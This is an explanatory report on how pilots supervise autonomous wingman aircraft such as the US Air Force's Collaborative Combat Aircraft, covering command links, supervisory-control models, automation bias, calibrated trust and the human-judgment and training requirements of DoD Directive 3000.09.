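# Commanding autonomous wingman aircraft: supervision, predictability, trust and training on AI vulnerabilities

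## What wingman aircraft are and how they are commanded

A wingman aircraft is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies with crewed aircraft and carries out tasks their crews assign. Journalists and manufacturers often call it a loyal wingman. The best-documented effort to field such aircraft is the United States Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, and CCA also refers to the jets bought under it. Software flies each aircraft, while a commander, usually a fighter pilot in flight, gives it tasks and is responsible for what it does. The commander's work is supervisory control, which means setting goals for a machine, watching it and stepping in when needed, instead of steering it.

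The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists the missions the Air Force has in mind: air-to-air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving enemy radars and radios), targeting and reconnaissance. Much of the appeal is lower cost. The US fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because fighters are so expensive, while China has built long-range missiles and air defences that make it harder to control the sky with few aircraft. Air Force officials estimate that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter, so the service could buy more of them and risk them where it would not risk a pilot. Officials also expect to save on upkeep by doing much of the training virtually and flying the real aircraft less, which would mean that many commanders get to know their wingmen mainly in a simulator.

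Ground crews fly remotely piloted drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper over a live data link. The makers of wingman aircraft have dropped that arrangement. Tyler Gavin, an engineer at the defence company Anduril, told a conference covered by Aerospace America (2026) that his firm deliberately avoided putting "a stick and throttle in a box". An earlier programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had a similar aim. *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes a move from several operators for each drone to one mission commander directing every drone on the mission.

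A commander can send a wingman aircraft out, change its task, call it back and use it again the next day. A guided missile also steers itself, and some missiles pick out their own targets late in flight, but a missile flies only once. The industry calls wingman aircraft "attritable", meaning cheap enough to risk losing. In Breaking Defense's *The autonomous CCA wingmen of 2030 may look nothing like today's assumptions* (2026), the Honeywell executive Matthew Milas warns against reading that as disposable. He expects the aircraft to return, be serviced and build up flight hours. Repeated use also gives crews a record of how the same aircraft behaved on earlier flights, which a missile cannot provide.

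### The US programme at the end of 2026

No CCA was in operational service in December 2026. The Air Force had ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. Their prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the service wants the first aircraft in use around the end of the decade and at least 500 in its inventory by 2032.

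The target of at least 500 aircraft by 2032 emerged in September 2026. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) described it as a step up from earlier plans. In June, the U.S. Air Force's release on the production contracts, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, had given a figure of just over 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The Air Force also took delivery of a new FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*). The fiscal 2027 budget request contains $1.4 billion for development and testing and $1.1 billion for buying aircraft, according to *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026).

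Pilots will command these aircraft first from the F-22, then from the F-35 and the future F-47. An F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in flight for the first time in early October 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Officials and companies have suggested ratios of three to eight aircraft per fighter, but the number is not settled. The Air Force also plans to give the CCAs their own squadrons, according to a news digest from AIAA, the American aeronautics institute. A fighter pilot may therefore command aircraft from another unit and not see its maintainers and software specialists every day.

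The Air Force buys the software separately from the airframes. In June it put six companies into a six-year contract pool and gave three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) money to speed up work on their products. It intends to name a main supplier by summer 2027, but it can license software from any of the six throughout the contract. This is awkward for commanders because two FQ-44s that look identical could run different companies' software, and a familiar aircraft could behave differently after an update.

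Other countries are also developing wingman aircraft. Boeing first developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat for the Royal Australian Air Force. It flew in Valiant Shield, a large Pacific exercise, in 2026 with an American experimental unit involved, though it is not part of the US programme (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). In Europe, Airbus and the German start-up Helsing, with its CA-1 Europa, are working on their own concepts, while the Netherlands has signed a letter of intent to join the American effort. Turkey's Baykar first flew its Kızılelma jet in December 2022. China unveiled the FH-97A, meant to accompany fighters such as the J-20, in 2022, according to *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. It paraded newer uncrewed jets in Beijing in September 2025. The US Navy and Marine Corps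 also have programmes and coordinate closely with the Air Force on control systems.

### One task, from order to weapon release

An F-22 pilot might want an FQ-44 to fly ahead and search a block of sky for enemy fighters. Tests and officials' statements show roughly how that order would reach the FQ-44, though the Air Force may change the details before the wingman aircraft enter service.

The pilot selects a task on a cockpit display, which in tests has usually been a touchscreen tablet. Lt. Col. Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command calls such orders intent-based commands. The pilot specifies what the aircraft should do, and the software determines the headings and throttle settings. In TWZ's *Coders In Fighter Squadrons Likely Coming As Drone Revolution Looms*, an Air Force official gave the example of ordering a drone to "fly formation off me", for which the system already has the parameters.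 A search task needs more parameters, such as the limits of the area and how long to stay.

Few people in the field seem to see the tablet as a permanent solution. Michael Atwood of General Atomics tried one in a jet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane" while thinking about a second aircraft, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. A Lockheed Martin manager described the tablet as perhaps the fastest way to begin experiments. The problem was still unsolved on 1 December 2026, when Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that connecting all the sensors could overwhelm pilots with data. He wants the pilot's decisions to be simple even when the systems behind them are complex.

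A datalink carries the order to the wingman. In the demonstration that TWZ described, an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20, stood in for the wingman. Engineers fitted compatible software-defined radios to both aircraft and connected the pilot's tablet through a computing module on the F-22. The link can also be indirect. In a May 2026 test, a pilot in a parked F-35 sent tactical commands to an airborne MQ-20 over a beyond-line-of-sight connection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*.

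On board the FQ-44, software called mission autonomy turns the commander's task into manoeuvres, sensor use and coordination with other aircraft. In the search example, it would work out a route into the area, point the sensors and adjust the plan if another aircraft got in the way. Separate flight software keeps the aircraft in the air and executes the manoeuvres. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines how the two connect, so that one company's mission autonomy can run on another's airframe. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports such a pairing, in which Collins Aerospace software directed a YFQ-42A.

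Either layer can fail. *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reported that General Atomics traced the April 2026 crash of one of its prototypes to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. By that account, the fault lay in the software that flies the aircraft, not in tactics. A commander in the air would see only an aircraft doing something unexpected, and might not be able to tell quickly which layer was at fault.

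While it searches, the FQ-44 sends back information over the link, including its position and fuel state. Testers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida flew an F-15E and an F-16 with two XQ-58 drones under autonomous control, and then recommended how a cockpit should display the autonomy's status and its intent, meaning what the aircraft is about to do next. Intent is harder to show than position or fuel, particularly when the software has learned its tactics by trial and error in simulation (deep reinforcement learning) instead of following rules written by an engineer. Maj. Trent McMullen, who described the Eglin tests, wants crews to be able to question such software after a mission, much as they question a pilot in a debrief.

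If the FQ-44 finds an aircraft it classes as an enemy, the software can recommend an attack but does not fire on its own. Borger reports in Aerospace America that a human operator confirms that the target is hostile and authorises the weapon release. The Eglin testers built the same step into their experiments by making the software request permission before every simulated shot. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which Borger cites as the source of this requirement, calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that no rule requires a human in the loop. The permission step is therefore better understood as a choice about how to use these aircraft, and a later government could choose differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons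 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that some existing weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy restrict them to a semi-autonomous role.

### When the link drops or control changes hands

Commanding a wingman depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam. When remotely piloted drones lose their link, they follow a pre-programmed procedure, such as flying home, making an emergency landing, or continuing on a set path until the connection returns. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project on civil air traffic, found that these procedures varied among manufacturers and operators, which made the aircraft harder for controllers to predict. Fighter pilots sharing crowded airspace with a wingman that had lost its link would have the same difficulty at much higher speed.

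Mission autonomy can also let an aircraft continue its mission without communications, an ability that Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* counts among the main attractions of autonomy. An aircraft that turned for home whenever it lost contact would be of little use near enemy jammers, since jamming alone could remove it from the fight. If it continued, however, commanders could not correct orders that had become wrong, for example because friendly aircraft had entered the area. The Air Force has said little publicly about when the FQ-42 and FQ-44 will turn back and when they will continue.

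Some written guidance covers the narrower question of weapons. A 2012 U.S. Department of Defense directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, if they lost communications, must not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive that replaced it requires a system to break off an engagement or obtain further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. An aircraft that has lost its link cannot obtain that input, so it would have to break off. That requirement does not apply to an attack that stays within its limits. A commander who approves a target just before the link fails may be unable to withdraw the approval, and needs to know beforehand what the aircraft will do with it.

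Control can also pass deliberately from one person to another. In early 2026, a YFQ-42A carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours, according to Military Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026), so the commander need not be in a cockpit. According to CSIS, a pilot close to the fight can react faster, while a command centre sees more of the campaign and can concentrate aircraft where they matter most. In the paper's example, F-35s and their wingmen are hunting enemy fighters when the command centre learns of an attack on a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles away. It sends the wingmen to defend that aircraft, and the F-35 pilots continue at greater risk than they had planned for.

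The handover in this example makes military sense, but a pilot who misses the message will still be counting on missiles that are no longer there. Trevithick and Altman report that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to pass control of each other's aircraft back and forth, which would make handovers more frequent. At each handover, both commanders need to agree on who controls the aircraft, what task it is carrying out and which targets are already approved.

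### In the loop, on the loop, and the errors to expect

With a human in the loop, a machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The wingman aircraft now in testing use both arrangements. The commander is on the loop for flying, since the FQ-44 turns without waiting for approval, and in the loop for weapons, since it does not fire without approval. That approval is a weak safeguard if the pilot accepts whatever the display proposes. Breaking Defense describes wingman aircraft as a shift from in the loop to on the loop, though for the aircraft in testing this is true only of flying. It compares them with the Patriot air-defence system, which can act with considerable autonomy because incoming missiles leave too little time to wait for a human.

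Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its performance warrants. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on automated advice that is wrong. For example, the wingman's software labels a radar contact as hostile, and an F-22 pilot authorises the shot even though the F-22's own sensors suggest an airliner. It can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to act because the automation raised no alert. For example, the wingman runs short of fuel but no warning appears, and the pilot does not call it home even though the display shows the fuel falling.

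Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate calls for. If a wingman drifts out of its assigned airspace about once an hour, a pilot who stops checking after three quiet sorties is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong on the fourth. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. A pilot who has overridden every intercept route since the software chose a poor one last week may be flying worse intercepts.

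A commander needs calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how dependable the system is in the current conditions. This is hard to recognise from the outside. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter acquisition for the Air Force, said that pilots new to the CCA at first wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. Seck quotes him as saying that as they grew comfortable, their attitude became "Nah, I don't need to see that." Helfrich offered this as a sign of progress, and it may be one, but a pilot who was becoming complacent could say the same thing. Telling the two apart would require figures on how often the aircraft erred and how many of those errors the pilots caught.

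## Theories of supervision, predictability and trust

A pilot can correct a wingman only after noticing a problem and while there is still time to act. In a paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) wrote that supervisory control requires awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a radio link. A pilot's time and awareness depend on the number of aircraft, how much the software does without the pilot's approval, and how well the pilot can predict what it will do.

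### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise before some wait unattended for too long. The computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a wingman can fly for 90 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it. It occupies its commander for 15 seconds in every 105, or one-seventh of the time, so the commander could look after seven such aircraft in rotation. In general:

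fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "plus one" is the aircraft the commander is dealing with while the others fly on.

Neglect time depends on the task and the user as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets an obstacle. More obstacles in the same area shorten its neglect time. Users also step in early if they do not trust the robot, so a suspicious pilot would have a lower fan-out than a confident one with identical aircraft. A longer neglect time is not always better. Slowing the robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also gets less done. A robot that accepts very detailed instructions may run alone for longer, but may take so long to instruct that its operator saves no time.

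The formula applies to an operator who notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the delays that real people cause. An aircraft may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Adding this waiting time to the interaction time gives:

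fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the illustrative figure falls from seven aircraft to four (90 ÷ 30 + 1). Each aircraft then takes up a quarter of one person's attention, so a fighter pilot who needs half of theirs for flying and fighting can manage two.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version on 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Time lost to unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. In the busier of two sessions, including the delays reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was 36% with the most automated program, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another program highlighted busy periods and suggested schedule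 changes, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each program, so the comparison between them is weak evidence. Cummings and Mitchell also could not isolate the time people needed to reorient themselves when they switched between aircraft, so their interaction times include it.

Trevithick reports ratios of three to eight CCA per fighter, and the formula gives the time each wingman must be able to fly unattended at those ratios. If each intervention takes 30 seconds, including the wait, and the pilot can spare half their attention, that time is two and a half minutes with three wingmen and seven and a half minutes with eight. This seems easy on the way to a patrol area and very hard once missiles are in the air, so a single ratio for the whole mission is of little use.

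The formula also treats the aircraft as identical and independent, whereas a commander may have one wingman jamming a radar and two others relying on it. It uses averages, but an enemy attack could make every wingman need attention in the same ten seconds. It counts all delays equally, although an aircraft circling without orders is a smaller problem than one flying towards an airliner. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit. Workload measured with pilots in simulators is a better guide to how many wingmen a squadron could safely use.

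### Levels of automation and pre-agreed plays

Longer neglect times come mostly from giving the software more to do. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni et al., 2007) condenses a well-known ten-level scale of automation into the six levels below. The last column adds the likely drawbacks of each level for a commander.

| Level | What the computer does | Likely cost to the commander |
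|---|---|---|
| I | Offers no help | Little attention left for anything else |
| II | Offers every option | Time spent comparing options |
| III | Offers a selection of options | May overlook an option that the computer left out |
| IV | Suggests one option and acts if the person approves (management by consent) | May approve out of habit |
| V | Suggests one option and acts unless the person vetoes it in time (management by exception) | May miss the chance to veto |
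| VI | Decides and acts alone | May learn of an action only afterwards |

One aircraft can operate at several levels at once. The wingmen now in testing are close to level VI for steering and at level IV for weapons.

Cummings and colleagues compared earlier studies of people controlling several vehicles. Operators who had to navigate or make mission decisions by hand managed one or two aircraft. With partly automated navigation and management by consent, they managed four or five. The studies that reported eight and twelve vehicles involved one-way munitions, including Tomahawk missiles, which leave an operator little to do beyond choosing goals. The closest precedent for eight wingmen per fighter is therefore the supervision of such munitions by people who were not also flying a jet. All the studies used simulators, and expert observers generally judged whether performance was acceptable,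 so the numbers show a trend rather than a safe limit. In one model that also counted missed targets and delays, performance was best with two to four aircraft and fell markedly beyond about five.

Studies disagree about whether a person should approve each action (management by consent) or only veto actions (management by exception). Ruff and colleagues found that management by consent gave the best awareness, performance and trust with up to four aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell found that management by exception helped operators with scheduling because they no longer had to approve every step. In an experiment by Dunlap, operators using management by consent began to accept the software's usually correct proposals automatically, and the simulated aircraft destroyed more objects that were not targets.

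A commander can also delegate by calling a play, as a sports team does. A play is a named pattern of behaviour that the crew and the software's designers have agreed on beforehand. The Air Force official's "fly formation off me" is a simple example. In a more complex play, two FQ-44s might fly ahead with their radars on while a third stays back with its radar off and passes on what they find. The commander sets the area and time, and may keep the right to approve one step, such as crossing a border.

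A play shortens interaction time because the crew settles the details on the ground. The pilot also stays more aware than if the software devised its own plan, since the pilot knows the outline of what should happen. But the pilot may know much less about how the play is going, because an aircraft halfway through a play that no longer suits the situation can look the same on a cockpit display as one that is doing well. A large playbook would also strain the pilot's memory, since each play needs its own mental model and, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, people can keep only a few active at a time.

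### Predictability and understandability

A commander who can predict what a wingman will do needs to watch it less. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) treat predictability as a question of what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is right or wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes predictability from reliability because a failure can itself be predictable. For example, if an FQ-44's camera lost its target whenever it faced a low sun, the aircraft would be unreliable at dusk but still predictable, and a pilot could work around the fault by approaching from the west.

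Understandability is how well a person can tell why a system does what it does. A system can be predictable without being understandable, and vice versa. A pilot may learn that a wingman always breaks left under threat without knowing why. An engineer may know exactly why the software turns away from certain radar signals but be unable to predict which way it will turn tomorrow, because nobody knows which signals it will detect.

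Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, distinguishes the predictability of a system, of its operation in a given setting, and of its effects. If a wingman's software follows the same patterns when searching for enemy fighters as it did in testing, the system is predictable. The pilot may still not know which part of the sky it will search first, because that depends on the contacts it picks up during the flight. Even a pilot who foresees the route may not foresee effects such as the wingman's radar emissions drawing enemy fighters towards a nearby tanker.

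Learned behaviour makes autonomous aircraft harder to supervise, predict and trust. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) explains that a small change in the input to a modern machine-learning model can change its output drastically, and that testers cannot try every condition. Freezing the software before flight stops the aircraft from learning new behaviour in the air, but its inputs still vary from one sortie to the next. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) concludes that autonomous systems will suffer failures that are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Learned behaviour is also difficult to understand, because there may be no written rule for the engineer or pilot to look up.

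Test results go out of date when an enemy adapts. Enemy pilots who have seen how wingmen respond to a certain manoeuvre can repeat it to draw them out of position, or they can try to deceive the sensors. The software may then behave as it did in testing and still do something its commander did not expect. The wingman's behaviour also becomes harder to understand. If it suddenly turns away, the pilot may be unable to tell whether it has a fault, has been deceived, or has detected a real threat that the fighter's own sensors missed.

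Several aircraft together can also behave in ways that none of them does alone. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, warn that hidden interactions between autonomous systems can create feedback loops, and that machine learning may make these more likely. For example, two wingmen might each keep giving way to the other, so that neither holds its place in the search. Tests of a single aircraft would not reveal the problem, and data from either one alone would not be enough to explain it.

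Spazian and colleagues add that a machine's predictability and understandability vary with the setting and with what the operator knows. In 2021, they thought that systems performing every step of a mission autonomously were probably not feasible, desirable or lawful, but that limited autonomy in specific tasks and conditions could be. A commander can apply the same idea in flight by giving the wingman a smaller area, a shorter time or fewer kinds of target. The commander must then give orders more often, and so can handle fewer aircraft.

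Limits matter most where the software identifies targets. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), if developers build an opaque identification tool into a weapon that can engage targets by itself, the tool's mistakes may become attacks that nobody could have foreseen. The approval step on today's wingmen guards against this only if the pilot can independently check the identification.

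### Calibrated trust and when a check pays

*Trusted Partners*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), defines trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its tasks. People leave capable technology unused when they trust it too little, and rely on limited or untested technology when they trust it too much.

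John Lee and Katrina See gave the idea of calibrated trust much of its present form in a 2004 review of research on trust in automation. They also described resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in the system's capability, and specificity, which is whether that trust applies to particular parts of the system and particular moments. A pilot whose trust has good resolution and specificity might rely on an FQ-44 to hold formation, but rely on its aircraft identifications only in clear conditions and not under jamming.

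In decision theory, checking a wingman's work is worthwhile when the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the loss from making the check. Suppose an undetected error causes a loss of 100 units and a check causes a loss of 1. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 1%. At an error rate of 0.5%, skipping the check loses 0.5 units on average, less than the loss from checking. At 5%, skipping it loses 5 units on average.

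Suppose a wingman carries out 1,000 tasks, 900 in easy conditions with a 0.5% error rate and 100 in hard conditions with a 5% rate. Count each check by the pilot as a loss of 1 unit and each missed error as a loss of 100, and assume that checks catch every error. The overall error rate is 0.95%, so a pilot who knows only the average would expect to lose 0.95 units on each unchecked task. That is less than the loss from a check, so the pilot would never check and would lose 950 units in total. A pilot who checks everything loses 1,000. One who checks only in hard conditions loses 550, with 100 from checks and 450 from missed errors. These numbers are invented, but they show why a commander needs to know when the aircraft is likely to fail as well as how often.

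The example assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only half, the break-even error rate doubles to 2%. Checking also becomes a greater burden as the number of aircraft rises, because looking closely at one wingman leaves the others waiting. For a weapon release, if a wrongful shot counts as a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100, a check is worthwhile at any error rate above one in 10,000. A pilot who never checks will not discover that a software update has raised the error rate, which is a reason to check sometimes even when the rate is believed to be below break-even.

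### Whether reliability is enough

People will not necessarily trust a wingman the right amount, even if it is highly reliable. In *From Reliability to Fit*, an essay from the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) accepts reliability as a standard for software that classifies things, such as enemy vehicles, because someone can, at least in principle, check its answers and retrain it. Pfaff thinks reliability is a poor standard for software that produces plans or predicts what an enemy will do, because the best available plan may still fail and one based on a coincidence in the data may succeed.

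Pfaff writes mainly about software for army headquarters, and the argument applies only partly to wingman aircraft. Whether a radar contact is hostile has a right answer, but nobody can know beforehand which route will surprise the enemy. Intercepts are short, though, and engineers can simulate thousands of them, so a commander could still learn something from the success rate of the wingman's tactics. How much would depend on how closely the simulated enemy resembled the real one.

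Pfaff also discusses an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose the software errs on 5% of tasks and a wary pilot catches nine in ten errors. Then 0.5% of tasks go wrong. If better software errs on only 1% of tasks but the pilot relaxes and catches two in ten errors, 0.8% go wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, however, only 0.1% go wrong even if the pilot catches nothing. The danger is greatest when software is good enough that its users relax but still fails fairly often, and new wingman aircraft could well spend their first years in that range.

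### Whether commanders need explanations

Many researchers and officials hope that explainable AI, which can give people reasons for its outputs, will help commanders decide when to rely on it. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that it will help users much and argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design AI and find its faults. On this view, a soldier needs to know when a weapon will or will not work, and can learn that in training without knowing why. Wood compares opaque AI to animals used in combat, whose handlers can predict their behaviour without fully knowing what causes it. Explanations might even do harm by making users think the system is unlikely to make mistakes.

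Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) take the other side in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* gives practical reasons for that position: commanders may be unable or unwilling to trust advice that nobody can explain, and explanations can help users avoid some mishaps. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), prompted by a conference on cyber operations, asks whether an AI process whose outcome nobody can explain can count as discriminating in the sense the law of war requires.

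Much of the dispute is about whether pilots can learn to predict opaque software from experience alone. Wood's comparison with animals is weakest on this question, because an overnight update can change how a wingman behaves, whereas a dog changes little from one day to the next. Experience is also a poor guide to rare failures. A fault that appears on one sortie in 500 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a pilot's first 50. Engineers who understand the cause could warn pilots before they encounter the fault, so explanations of the software may be valuable to commanders even if only engineers read them.

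Wood's case is stronger while the pilot is fighting. In the earlier example, spending 15 more seconds reading an explanation at each intervention would cut the number of aircraft one person could supervise from four to three. Wood would instead put the effort into close teamwork between people and machines, but the evidence for that has limits too. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems found that most took place in laboratories.

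Time pressure eases after landing. Spazian and colleagues hold that a review after an attack has to establish why the system behaved as it did and whether those responsible could reasonably have anticipated the results. A pilot who predicted well what the system would do throughout the sortie could say whether the results were reasonably foreseeable, but not why the system acted as it did.

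## What policy and law require of the aircraft, the commander and the training

A commander answers for what a wingman attacks, so whether anyone could have foreseen the attack is a legal question as well as a practical one. The main U.S. policy on this is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the revision had lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

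On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive again and ordered a review every year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, published that summer, still listed January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. Any later version could change the requirements of the 2023 text.

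The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but it also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, without giving figures for any of these qualities. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which is close to supervisory control. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That should cover an update to a wingman's mission autonomy, although nobody would have to tell the pilot. A week after the memorandum appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rapid rewrite could compress testing or curtail human judgment over the use of force.

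### What the aircraft must do

Under the 2023 directive, testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon system works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. A fair reading is that an FQ-44 needs test flights against opponents who have studied its behavior and are free to change their tactics. The directive's definition of failure covers failures caused by jamming, spoofing, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines, so a wingman that attacks a decoy has failed even if its software ran as written.

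The directive sets no numerical limit on failures. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements, meaning uses of force against the wrong people or objects, to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. Because it focuses on force, it also leaves out much of what a pilot needs to predict, such as whether a wingman will cut across an F-22's path. It does not apply to unarmed aircraft, so it would not cover a wingman carrying only cameras.

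Cockpit displays must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. A display could arguably meet this standard by showing that the software navigates and the pilot approves weapons, without showing where the aircraft will turn next. The testers at Eglin went further and recommended showing the autonomy's intent.

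The directive also calls for technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, but it does not require those personnel to include the pilot. An engineer who can explain the software after a flight might be enough, which would be consistent with Wood's view that explanations mainly help engineers.

Software changes made after initial operational testing must go through further tests to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy with new data. Rapid reprogramming helps when an enemy has found a weakness, but it also means that pilots must learn changes more often.

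### When a wingman counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. It is semi-autonomous if an operator has to pick the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that it attacks. The software may still find, track and rank those targets and determine when to fire.

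For wingman aircraft, the boundary between the two can depend on the wording of an order, even when the pilot might enter either order with almost the same taps on a tablet. A pilot who sees four enemy fighters on the display and sends a wingman to attack them has selected a specific target group, because the directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of one. If the pilot instead tells the wingman to attack any fighter of that model in a block of airspace, the pilot has selected a type of target, which does not count as a specific group, and the wingman would be acting as an autonomous weapon.

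An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before fielding. The requirement covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a wingman with an autonomous attack mode would need approval even if squadrons rarely used that mode. Some defensive uses are exempt, probably including a supervised wingman that shoots down missiles fired at the crewed fighter. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements to test the system and train its operators.

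Just Security doubts that these categories are precise enough for different kinds of target groups and for new platforms that use AI in new ways. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for a wider definition that would treat software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The difference would matter if such software sent an F-22 pilot a ranked list of targets and the pilot approved the first one each time. Under the 2023 definitions, the wingman that fired would be semi-autonomous, even if the pilot had added little to the choice.

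### What the training must cover

The military services must certify that operators are trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics, so that they can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and follow the law of war. They must also periodically review their training to ensure that operators and commanders understand the limits of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions, "including as a result of possible adversary actions". This review requirement is the closest the directive comes to requiring training on AI vulnerabilities.

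It does not specify a number of hours, a pass mark or a refresher after each software update. A squadron could cite either an hour of slides on jamming or a week of simulator sorties with deceived sensors as evidence of compliance. The certificate records that a pilot has had the training, but need not record whether the pilot can recognise when the software has labelled an airliner as hostile.

Before a weapon that goes through senior review is fielded, officials outside the service must verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, so if the Air Force fields its first wingmen without an autonomous attack mode, it will largely judge its own training.

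NSPM-11 adds a general AI curriculum for national security personnel, due within 120 days. It is to cover the capabilities and limitations of AI systems and how to use them under current guidance. A course for an audience this wide could teach pilots that image classifiers can be deceived, but pilots would still need to learn how the software on their own wingmen fails.

### International and allied texts

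The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limitations, make judgments suited to the context and mitigate the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, but it covers automation bias, which Directive 3000.09 does not mention. Checking whether training had mitigated the bias would require measuring both how often pilots reject wrong recommendations and how often they accept right ones, because a pilot who rejected every recommendation would score perfectly on the first measure without being an effective commander.

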